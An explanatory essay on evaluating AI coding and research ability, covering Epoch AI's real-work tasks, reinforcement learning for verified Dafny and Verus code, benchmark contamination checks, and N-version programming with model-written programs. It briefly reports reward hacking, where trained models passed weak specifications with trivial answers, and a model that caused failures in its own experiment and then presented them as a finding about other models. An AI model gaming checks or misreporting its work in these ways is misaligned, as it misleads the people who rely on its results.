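The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This works best when one factor explains most of the differences between models. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard the group expects of its employees.

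The leading models had also fallen short in an earlier round, in October. As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain, the score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the model's work satisfies, and at 100% the group would be happy to hand the task over to the model. In that round, the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led with an average of 65% each, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about what the models could do. (GPT-5's low DafnyBench score in 2025 may have had a similar cause.)

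The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so the tie at 65% doesn't show that the two models are equally good at this work. If the difference between their scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error over 11 tasks is about 6 points, and a gap must reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. A different set of tasks might easily have put either model several points ahead.

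The benchmarks behind the index don't all favour the same model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, of the October pair, GPT-6 Astra led on the general index by 166 to 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. These gaps are small and may not last, since Mantell and Stewart later give Fable 5.1 a general score of 166.

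Practice could help explain why models that top the benchmarks still fall short at work. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. A model trained this way would look better on the index than on tasks that no developer had seen. But Epoch AI's tasks may also need abilities that most benchmarks don't measure, since benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train the models on examples of Epoch AI's work and test them again. Because these models are closed, only their developers could be sure of training them equally.

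## Changing a model's training while keeping the prompt

Outsiders can retrain open-weight models, though not the best closed ones. If a researcher trains an open-weight model further and repeats a test with the same prompts, any change in the score too large to be chance comes from the training. Several recent studies use this method on coding tests.

### Learning Dafny from a verifier

Max Tan, in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used reinforcement learning to teach open-weight Qwen models to write verified Dafny programs. The first model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, practised on 618 tasks from the APPS part of the vericoding benchmark and wrote eight answers to each. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it did neither or changed the specification. Training then made the better answers to each task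 more likely, according to their advantage over the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

On 265 tasks outside the training set, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. But some answers passed by exploiting weak specifications. One postcondition required only that the result be zero or more, so the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that calculated the required result, and the model called it. Tan examined logged answers to only five tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

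Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks, and kept 1,149 that seemed hard enough, matched their descriptions and didn't give too much of the solution away. On these tasks the 7B model's average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had up to four attempts per task, saw the verifier's errors after each failure, and earned more for succeeding early. It solved 5.4% of the test tasks before training and 31.1% afterwards. (The thesis's abstract compares 31.1% with 9.7%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward.)

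Much of this improvement came from learning the answer format and the Dafny language. At the start, about 70% of the larger model's answers broke the required format and only about 5% compiled. By the end, 1–2% broke the format and about 67% compiled, while the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. Among programs that compiled, the share that verified fell, probably because the few that compiled at first were for easy tasks. The model also learned little about repairing proofs. In 320 logged runs on test tasks, it recovered from a failed first attempt only three times. A model that mainly lacked exposure to Dafny would improve in much the same way.

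The same tasks can also give two models very different amounts of useful practice. If all of a model's answers to a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. For a model that solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of K answers contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 50% chance of answering a problem correctly, four independent answers have an 88% chance of including both a correct and an incorrect one. If the model has a 2% chance, that figure falls to 8%. A model that starts out weak may therefore stay weak after nominally equal training because it rarely had a success to learn from.

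### From Dafny to Rust

Tan tested the trained models only on Dafny and left other verifiers to future work. Testing them in an unfamiliar language, such as Verus, would help show whether they learned something general. Dafny's syntax and the patterns common in a Dafny benchmark are little use in Verus, but knowing how to find a loop invariant or respond to a failed proof is useful in both. An improvement that disappears in Verus therefore probably came from narrow practice.

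Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. The model had up to 20 turns per task to run the verifier, execute its code and submit programs. Its reward depended on how many proof obligations (the separate facts that the verifier must establish) it met. A program that meets four of five obligations earns more than one that meets one of five, so the model can learn even when none of its programs is fully proved. A complete proof earned a large bonus, and cheating led to a penalty.

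| Test (writing both code and proof) | Language used in training? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, held-out tasks | Yes | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| HumanEval in Dafny | Yes | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval in Verus | No | 17.2% | 36.6% |

The Verus result covers 93 tasks and is statistically significant. The model gained 1.0 in log-odds in Verus and 1.7 on the HumanEval tasks in Dafny, so roughly 60% of the improvement carried over to a language and verifier it had not practiced with. When the model only had to add proof hints to existing Verus programs, its score rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

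On the Verus code-writing tasks, the share of turns with no usable action rose from 51.0% to 70.4% after training, and the model reached the turn limit on 91% of tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's difficulty with Rust and Verus syntax. The model still did better after training because the programs it submitted were correct much more often. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the harness, which was the same in training and testing. Repeating the Verus test in a different harness would show how much.

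In the same study, Ma and colleagues trained five Qwen models of different sizes on the same Dafny tasks, and the gap between the smallest and the largest grew. The 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 13.9% to 27.0% on DafnyBench, while the 35-billion-parameter model went from 66.1% to 93.5%. A lack of Dafny practice therefore doesn't explain the smaller model's low score well. But the practice wasn't quite equal, because the largest model made eight attempts at each training task and the others made four. The largest model also belongs to a newer generation.

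The training method can affect a model's accuracy as much as the training data. When the 35B model was trained to imitate the correct reference proofs, its DafnyBench score fell from 66.1% to 53.2%. It reached 71.0% when training rewarded only complete proofs, and 93.5% when training gave partial credit. The reference proofs were finished answers, so the model couldn't learn from them what to do after a failed attempt, which the test often required. These scores are slightly inflated because Ma and colleagues reported the version of each model that did best on the held-out tasks.

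Results were similar on tasks that differed less from the training tasks. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 300 programs that, unlike those in training, chained several functions together. Its specifications verified 8.3% of the time after imitation alone and 14.0% after reinforcement learning was added. When only verification was rewarded, the models learned to write trivial specifications, so the team also rewarded specifications at least as strong as a reference version.

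### Choosing pretraining text to match a benchmark

Developers can also favour certain tasks much earlier, when they choose the pretraining text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with over 500 models. The researchers compare 10 million web documents with the training questions of ten benchmarks and score each document by its similarity to the closest question. They then train a simple classifier to predict these scores for the rest of the collection, and by default they keep the top 10% of the text.

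Models trained on the selected text did as well as models trained with 2.1 times as much computing power on text from a strong existing filter. They improved on nine of the ten benchmarks. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers removed text that overlapped with the test questions, and even the best-matched documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples.

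None of the ten benchmarks involves writing code, so the study doesn't measure how much the same method would change code accuracy. It shows that two models with the same size and training budget can score differently because one developer's training text happened to suit the test. Targeting the ten benchmarks reduced the models' broader abilities. When the researchers targeted 39 different benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the existing filters on the original ten, so some of the benefit didn't depend on targeting those ten.

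### Problems from before and after the cut-off

Most people comparing models can't see the training data, so they check indirectly whether it contains the test problems. A model can't have memorised a problem that appeared after its training data's cut-off date, so researchers compare its scores on problems from before and after that date. If it solves 50% of the older problems and 35% of the newer ones, some of the 15-point drop may come from memorised answers.

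The newer problems might also be harder. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove that it is impossible to separate leakage from legitimate differences between older and newer questions using a model's scores alone. They tested five models on forecasting questions whose outcomes came after the models' cut-offs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, probably because a model's knowledge of the world goes out of date.

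Their solution is to compare the model with others whose cut-offs are much later:

jump = (model − comparison models) before the cut-off − (model − comparison models) after it

Suppose the comparison models solve 70% of the older problems and 64% of the newer ones. Harder problems would then explain 6 points of the 15-point drop, and the remaining 9 would suggest leakage. If leakage is the cause, this extra drop should appear at the model's own cut-off and not at other dates.

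Zhang and Stadie applied this to LiveCodeBench, which records when each problem appeared. GPT-4o had a jump of 9.0 points at its October 2023 cut-off, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cut-off. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates tested. The problem may not be limited to these older models, since GPT-5.5 had a jump at its own cut-off on forecasting questions.

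Jumps of this size could easily change a ranking. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) points out that leakage can distort comparisons in either direction. Scores move closer together if every model has memorised the same problems, and further apart if only some have. In the second case, part of the apparent difference in ability comes from the models' different cut-off dates.

Leakage may also affect some programming languages more than others. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 19.2 points in Java (to 32.8%) and 14.2 points in Scala (to 21.6%) on problems from after its cut-off, but stayed low and steady in OCaml and Haskell. If the later problems were just harder, we might expect a drop in all four languages. But the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had less room to fall, so the comparison doesn't clearly separate leakage from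 difficulty.

Another check is to alter the problems. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. The gap between original and altered problems shrank from 38.2 points to 23.1, which implies that accuracy on the altered versions fell only from about 44% to 41%. The newer problems therefore don't seem much harder in general, and memorisation is a likely reason for the high score on the older ones. Memorisation can't explain the whole gap between original and altered problems, because GPT-4o's training data ended before 2024 and it still scored 23 points lower on the altered versions of that year's problems. The difference between the two gaps, about 15 points, might reasonably be due to memorisation.

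Newer models show less obvious signs of leakage. *InteractBench* (2026) finds no sharp drop in score by problem year for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, it plots the average score on all problems after each year, which would smooth out a drop at any one date. Even without that smoothing, a flat curve wouldn't rule out leakage, as Zhang and Stadie's proof shows.

### Putting test problems into the training data

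Researchers can measure the effect of a leak more easily if they create it themselves. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its training data. They first searched that data for reworded versions of test problems, meaning any example that would teach a model to solve the test problem too. They found at least one for every MBPP problem. Standard filters, which look for matching strings of text or similar code, together caught less than 1% of these matches.

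Spiesberger and colleagues then trained the model further on half of the MBPP problems, using either exact copies or reworded versions. Before this training, it solved 46.4% of MBPP and 55.3% of HumanEval.

| Training examples | MBPP problems used in training | Other MBPP problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

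Exact copies helped mostly with the copied problems, as would be expected if the model had memorised the answers. Reworded versions helped less with those problems, but the model also gained about 12 points on HumanEval, a separate benchmark. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the 7-point gain on the other MBPP problems could be chance, while the HumanEval gain is less likely to be. Training on reworded problems seems closer to ordinary practice than training on exact copies. This makes it difficult to distinguish a model that has seen the test from one that has studied the subject, especially for short, common exercises like these.

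Leaked benchmark data doesn't always raise a model's score, and its effect can fade. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares training runs with and without leaked data and finds that the leak inflated scores on some benchmarks, but the LeetCode score was near zero in both runs. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), leaked MBPP problems gave a small Qwen model a large advantage at first, which shrank as pretraining continued on other text. Post-training could then widen the gap again, so a leak whose effect seems to have faded may still affect the released model.

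### Removing and rewriting parts of the prompt

Changes to the prompt can also reveal what a model has learned in training. In *CodeSCM*, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) divide a prompt into four parts: the written instructions, the code structure, the names in the code, and the examples of inputs and outputs. They connect these in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can affect what. Each part should influence the program the model writes through its meaning. The graph represents meaning as two hidden variables, one for the language and one for the code. The program determines whether the tests pass.

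The graph defines two measurements. The total effect of a part is the accuracy lost when it is missing. The direct effect is the change in accuracy when its form changes but its meaning doesn't. A model that responded only to meaning would have a direct effect of zero.

Without the written instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on HumanEval with stricter tests fell from 81.7% to about 40%. Gupta and colleagues consider the remaining 40% a sign of memorisation, but the model could have worked out many tasks from the function's name and the examples, such as a function called `intersperse` with one worked example. They found a more specific sign of memorisation when they replaced the function names with a standard one and GPT-4 Turbo still wrote the original name in 11.5% of the HumanEval tasks and 7.2% of the MBPP tasks. It may have guessed some of these names from the instructions, so the percentages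 don't show exactly how many problems it had memorised.

To measure the direct effect of the examples, Gupta and colleagues replaced each equality with two inequalities. For instance, the prompt stated that an output is at least 4 and at most 4, rather than equal to 4. GPT-4 Turbo lost 2.4 points on HumanEval, which is only four problems, and 6.3 points on MBPP. Equalities are far more common in code, so a model may handle them better because it saw more of them in training.

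On HumanEval, the same change widened the gap between two models from 2.5 points to 10.3. With the original examples, WizardCoder-15B scored 53.0% and Llama-3-8B scored 55.5%. With the rewritten examples, WizardCoder fell to 40.9% and Llama to 51.2%.

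## Twelve models, five programming languages and three prompts

Most of the experiments so far changed one or two things at a time. *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs* (Campos, 2026) describes one that changed the model, the programming language and the prompt together. Campos and colleagues gave 12 models 224 programming problems. They measured how often each program was correct, and whether programs from different models failed on the same inputs.

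The second measurement comes from an old idea in safety engineering called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. This works best with failure independence, meaning that one program's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that another fails on it. A well-known 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that programs written by people often lack this independence. Language models can produce extra versions with almost no effort, so the team wanted to know whether programs written by models fail more independently.

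The strongest of the twelve models were GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1-mini, none of which was a leading model in 2026. The rest included small and older models such as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Claude 3 Haiku.

### Choosing the problems and tests

The problems came from a larger benchmark of 1,651 contest problems, which Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, had already given to six of the twelve models. The team increased the tests to at least 20 per problem, ran the six models' existing programs on them, and used the results to remove problems that were too hard or too easy:

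- 824 were too hard, because fewer than half of the programs passed even a third of the tests.
- 342 were too easy, because more than half of the programs passed at least 95% of the tests.
- 255 had reference solutions that averaged under 50 lines.
- 6 allowed more than one correct output.

For the remaining 224 problems, the team built new tests with the help of GPT-5-mini, which was not one of the twelve models tested. One GPT-5-mini agent wrote scripts to generate inputs, and another checked that the inputs obeyed the problem's limits. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed or a network in which every point connects to every other. To check the tests, the team put small bugs into correct solutions, and the tests caught 86.1% of them. Some of the bugs they missed did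 not change the program's output.

The models received each problem with three prompts. The baseline prompt asked for the program, the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason step by step first, and the "out-of-the-box" prompt asked for an unconventional or creative solution. The team left out prompts with a worked example because earlier work had found almost no benefit. In PROBE, adding one example changed each model's pass@1 by at most about 1 point. Khojah and colleagues had found that examples help, but PROBE's descriptions already specify the input and output formats, so an example adds little information.

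Each model wrote five programs, at temperature 0.6, for every combination of problem, language and prompt. That makes 12 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in total.

### The effect of each factor on accuracy

| What changed | Highest share fully correct | Lowest share fully correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80.0% (GPT-OSS-120B) | under 30% (several models) | over 50 points |
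| Language | 45.0% (Java) | 34.8% (C) | 10.2 points |
| Prompt | 42.8% (chain-of-thought) | 37.8% (out-of-the-box) | 5.0 points |

The percentages in the table only make sense as shares of all the programs written, although the team presents them as shares of the programs that passed a set of basic tests. Before the main analysis, the team set aside three of these tests per problem and discarded every program that failed any of them, which removed 40.8% of the programs. Another 40.2% passed every test, and the remaining 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed some others. The five languages average 40.2% and so do the three prompts, which is exactly the share of all programs that were fully correct. Among programs that passed the basic tests, the overall share would be 40.2/59.2, or 68%, and five languages that all score 45% or less can't average 68%. The model figures also fit this reading,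 which implies that the seven weakest models averaged about 21%.

The model clearly mattered most, though twelve models of very different ages and sizes would be expected to differ more than three prompts. The three prompts also contained the same information about the task. Leaving out a requirement, as Akli and colleagues did, could have lowered accuracy by much more than 5 points.

The gap between languages also varies by model. In PROBE's full set, GPT-4.1-mini's programs passed 70% of tests in Python and 67% in Rust. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 38% and 24%, largely because 42% of its Rust programs didn't compile. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that having little Rust in the training data affects smaller models more. Rust's strict compiler could also produce this pattern, since it rejects small mistakes that Python would let through. Telling models what went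 wrong and giving them two chances to revise raised pass@1 by 6 points in Rust and 4 in Python. Most of the gain in Rust came from fixing programs that hadn't compiled.

### What the choice of problems did to the gaps

Selecting problems of medium difficulty probably widened all three gaps. A problem that every model solves, or that every model fails, adds nothing to the difference between them. The same advantage in log-odds also produces a smaller percentage-point gap on very easy or very hard problems. In PROBE, for example, which sorts problems into four levels by the complexity of their reference solutions, GPT-4.1-mini led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 42 points on the second-easiest level (51% against 9%) but by only 17 on the hardest (20% against 3%).

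The selection of problems may also have favoured some models, because it used programs from only six of the twelve. The team kept a problem only if at most half of those six models' programs were nearly perfect. This limit did not apply to the other six models, which included the two highest scorers, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. That could explain part of their lead over GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 71.2%.

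Some models may also score higher because their training data included the problems. The problems come from a collection published in 2021, and any of the twelve models could have been trained on it. The team gives good reasons to think that memorised solutions didn't cause the shared failures, one being that a correctly memorised program doesn't fail. But memorised solutions would still raise a model's accuracy, and the experiment can't separate that effect from ability.

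### A score for shared failures

Two programs that each fail often will sometimes fail on the same test by chance. To allow for this, the team compared the number of shared failures with the number expected under independence. If program i fails F_i of the T tests and program j fails F_j, the expected number of shared failures is

E = F_i F_j / T

The score is the difference between the actual number, S, and the expected number, divided by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce:

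z = (S − E) / √[F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1))]

Suppose two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests. The expected overlap is 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 tests, and the standard deviation is 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. That would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so it is good evidence against independence. If they share only two failures, z is 1.6, and an overlap of two or more would happen by chance about 18% of the time. A z of 0 means the failures overlap as much as independence predicts, and a negative z means they overlap less.

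The team calculated this score for pairs of programs that had passed the three basic tests but failed at least one other.

| | Ordinary tests | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.04 | 3.39 |
| Pairs with a statistically significant overlap | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Reduction when the two programs come from different models | 0.36 | 0.78 |

The programs failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the team concludes that the failures are even more alike on edge cases. The rise in the score z from 2.04 to 3.39 exaggerates this change because z tends to grow with the number of tests, T. When two programs fail exactly the same tests, z equals √(T − 1), which is 3 for 10 tests and about 4.4 for 20.6. Dividing z by √(T − 1) gives the ordinary correlation between the two programs' failures, which rises from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. Edge cases do seem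 to make failures more alike, but by much less than the two-thirds rise in z.

Changing the prompt made almost no difference to the overlap. Pairs of programs from different prompts scored 0.03 lower than pairs from the same prompt, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Changing the language had a moderate effect that depended on which languages were paired. Two Python programs averaged 2.34, compared with 2.08 for a C++ and a Rust program and 1.88 for a Python and a Java program.

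The choice of model mattered most here too. The least similar pair of models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 0.80, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, both weak models, averaged 2.40. On edge cases, GPT-OSS-120B's programs scored 1.47 lower when paired with other models' programs than when paired with each other. A strong model's mistakes therefore differed more from other models' mistakes than a weak model's did, but its own programs still tended to repeat each other's mistakes.

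### Hard tests and shared habits

A high score doesn't prove that two models approach problems in the same way. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, but when some are harder than others, even programs written with no common influence will tend to fail on the same ones. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory of this effect that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. Suppose each program has a 10% chance of failing an easy test and a 50% chance of failing a hard one, and a problem has equal numbers of both. The average failure rate is 30%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of tests. The actual rate is the average of 0.1² and 0.5², which is 13%. The extra 4 percentage points equal the variance in failure rate between tests.

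Some of the 2.04 therefore comes from uneven test difficulty, which the team only partly dealt with by scoring edge cases separately. The cause makes little difference to someone hoping that a second program will work where the first fails, because both fail on the same input either way. It matters more for explaining why one model differs from another. Uneven difficulty affects pairs of programs from one model and pairs from two models alike, so it can't easily explain why programs from the same model fail on the same inputs more often.

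Other research appears to find the opposite, that stronger models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, and finds more agreement among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend after adjusting for accuracy. These studies compare wrong answers to questions, while the twelve-model experiment looks at which inputs break a program that is already mostly right, and leaves out programs that failed the basic tests. Both findings could be true, but the twelve-model result rests on only a few strong models.

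Newer models still fail on some of the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 63 hard contest problems to 18 models, and all 18 failed on five of them (7.9%). With only five shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. If each model had failed half of the problems independently, all 18 would have failed together on about one problem in 260,000. The best single model solved 82.5% of the problems, and choosing a correct answer whenever any of the 18 models gave one would have raised this to 92.1%.

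The value of switching languages is less settled. Almeida and colleagues tested 14 models on three simple tasks in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and counted a pair of programs as failing only when both were wrong. In one comparison on the 3n+1 task, the average program failed 1 test in 20,000. Pairing programs at random cut the failure rate by a factor of 4,790, and pairing a C++ program with a Java one cut it by a factor of 44,378. If programs failed independently, pairing would cut the rate by a factor of 20,000, so the C++ and Java programs failed together less often than independent programs would. But nearly every program in these pools was perfect, so a few faulty ones can change these factors enormously, and Almeida and colleagues warn against relying on the most extreme values. In the larger twelve-model experiment, no pair of languages came close to independence.

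### How much voting helped

The team also measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of a majority vote. Reliability here is the chance that a program, or a vote among programs, gives the right output on a test. Redundancy effectiveness is the share of the possible gain that the vote actually delivers:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its programs) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its programs)

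If three programs are each right on 80% of inputs and fail independently, at least two will be right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of inputs, a gain of 9.6 points. If the actual majority vote is right on 84%, it gains 4 points, so its effectiveness is 4/9.6, or 0.42. Effectiveness would be 1 if the programs failed independently and 0 if they were identical.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs: reliability | Three programs: effectiveness | Five programs: reliability | Five programs: effectiveness |
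|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Two or more models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Two or more languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two or more prompts | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

When the programs came from different models, voting achieved less than half the gain it would have if the programs failed independently, and this share barely changed between groups of three and groups of five. The share was much lower when all the programs came from a single model, at 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. In groups of three, all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with more of their own programs.

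Yet the same-model groups had the highest reliability, at 0.92 and 0.94, because most of them came from strong models. Each model wrote 75 programs per problem, and the filter removed far more of the weak models' programs. If a strong model has 70 programs left and a weak one has 30, the strong model has 2.3 times as many programs, but they form 13 times as many groups of three (54,740 against 4,060) and 85 times as many groups of five. This imbalance also helps explain why same-model groups became more reliable with five programs while their effectiveness fell. Effectiveness avoids most of this problem because it compares each vote with the programs in it.

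The average program had a reliability of 0.88, so voting added only 2 or 3 points. Campos explains that 0.88 is the average for individual solutions from all the models that passed the filter. It overstates how reliable a newly generated program would be, because it excludes the 40.8% of programs that failed a basic test. If those counted as wrong on every input, the average would be about 0.52, though many of them would get some inputs right.

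(The rounded averages don't reproduce the 0.43. Three independent programs with a reliability of 0.88 would reach 0.96 by voting, and a rise from 0.88 to 0.90 is only a quarter of that gain. Rounding accounts for some of the difference, and the rest probably comes from averaging over problems of unequal difficulty.)

The 0.88 is also the wrong baseline for someone who can choose a model, because GPT-OSS-120B alone had a reliability of 0.98. The most reliable pairing, which combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, had the highest effectiveness, at 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But effectiveness measures improvement over the programs in the group, and a weaker partner lowers the starting point. At the other extreme, voting among five programs from Ministral-3-14B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was less reliable than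 those programs were on average.

### Different failures with the same cause

Test results show where a program fails but not why, so the team read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. They mostly chose problems where the overlap between failures was especially high or low, so the sample isn't typical of all 224 problems.

When the overlap was high, the shared fault was usually easy to see. One problem involves a number K that can be very large. Many programs repeated a step K times when a direct calculation would have needed only a few operations, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them. In another problem, programs crashed on the same tests because they reserved too much memory for local variables.

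When the overlap was low, the programs often had the same fault anyway. In one problem, the program must decide whether matching values on a grid can be connected, which depends on the values' positions. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared one underlying error. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. Small differences in the code determined which tests exposed the error. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 11 of the 34 programs and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote six, so two of the twelve models produced half of them.

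## The Knight–Leveson experiment repeated with coding agents

The twelve models in Campos and colleagues' experiment wrote short contest programs without any tools. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested newer models inside full harnesses. It reused the specification and test procedure from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, so the agents can be compared with human programmers.

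### Twenty-seven programs from 1986

N-version programming dates from 1978 and adapts a hardware technique that runs three copies of a component so that two working copies can outvote a broken one. Three copies of one program would all contain the same bugs, so the versions have to be different. Suppose each program fails on 700 of every million inputs. If the failures are independent, two or more of the three will fail together on only about 1.5 inputs per million (3 × 0.0007²).

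In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 Pascal programs for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether two consecutive points were more than a given distance apart. It then combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The output was 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. Each program had to pass 200 random tests.

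The programs then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain the overlap.

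### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Ron and colleagues used five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each ran its own set of models, 23 in total, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Every model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, 69 programs in total. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, 15 example inputs with their outputs, and a function for comparing decimal numbers.

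After the same screening with 200 random tests, 48 programs remained. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 hadn't produced the required program, five had produced programs that crashed and four had produced programs that gave a wrong answer. On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

All 11 Codex programs that passed the screening were among the 27. If the faulty programs had been spread at random, this would have happened less than 0.1% of the time, although programs from the same model aren't really independent. Codex ran only GPT-5 models, and no other harness ran them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the harness.

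### Where the expected 115 comes from

To predict the number of shared failures, both experiments used the same formula. If program i fails on a share p_i of the inputs, then under independence the chances that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

P₁ = P₀ × Σ p_i / (1 − p_i)

and the expected number of shared failures over T inputs is

μ = T × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

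For the 48 programs, μ is 115.36. The actual number, K, was 429. The standard deviation is approximately √μ, so

z = (K − μ) / √μ = (429 − 115.36) / 10.74 = 29.2

Chance practically never produces a gap that large. However, most of the 115 comes from a single program. When failures are rare, μ is close to the sum of f_i f_j / T over all pairs of programs, where f is a program's number of failures. The 48 programs averaged 387.44 failures, or about 18,597 in total. The worst had 10,469 of these and the other 47 had 8,128, so the pairs that include the worst program contribute

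10,469 × 8,128 / 1,000,000 ≈ 85

Without that program, μ would be about 31. K would still be 429, because at least two other programs also failed on each of those 429 inputs. The ratio of actual to expected shared failures would rise from 3.7 to about 14. The worst program also had only a 12% chance of being included, because it failed on about 1% of inputs and had to pass 200 random tests.

The published totals imply that 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of them failed on no others. Eight of the 18 were in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python, so using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures.

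| | 1986, students | 2026, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |

### The wrong circle

The 419 shared failures come from conditions 9 and 14. Condition 9 is true if the list contains three points, a set number of places apart, that don't fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 includes the same check. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

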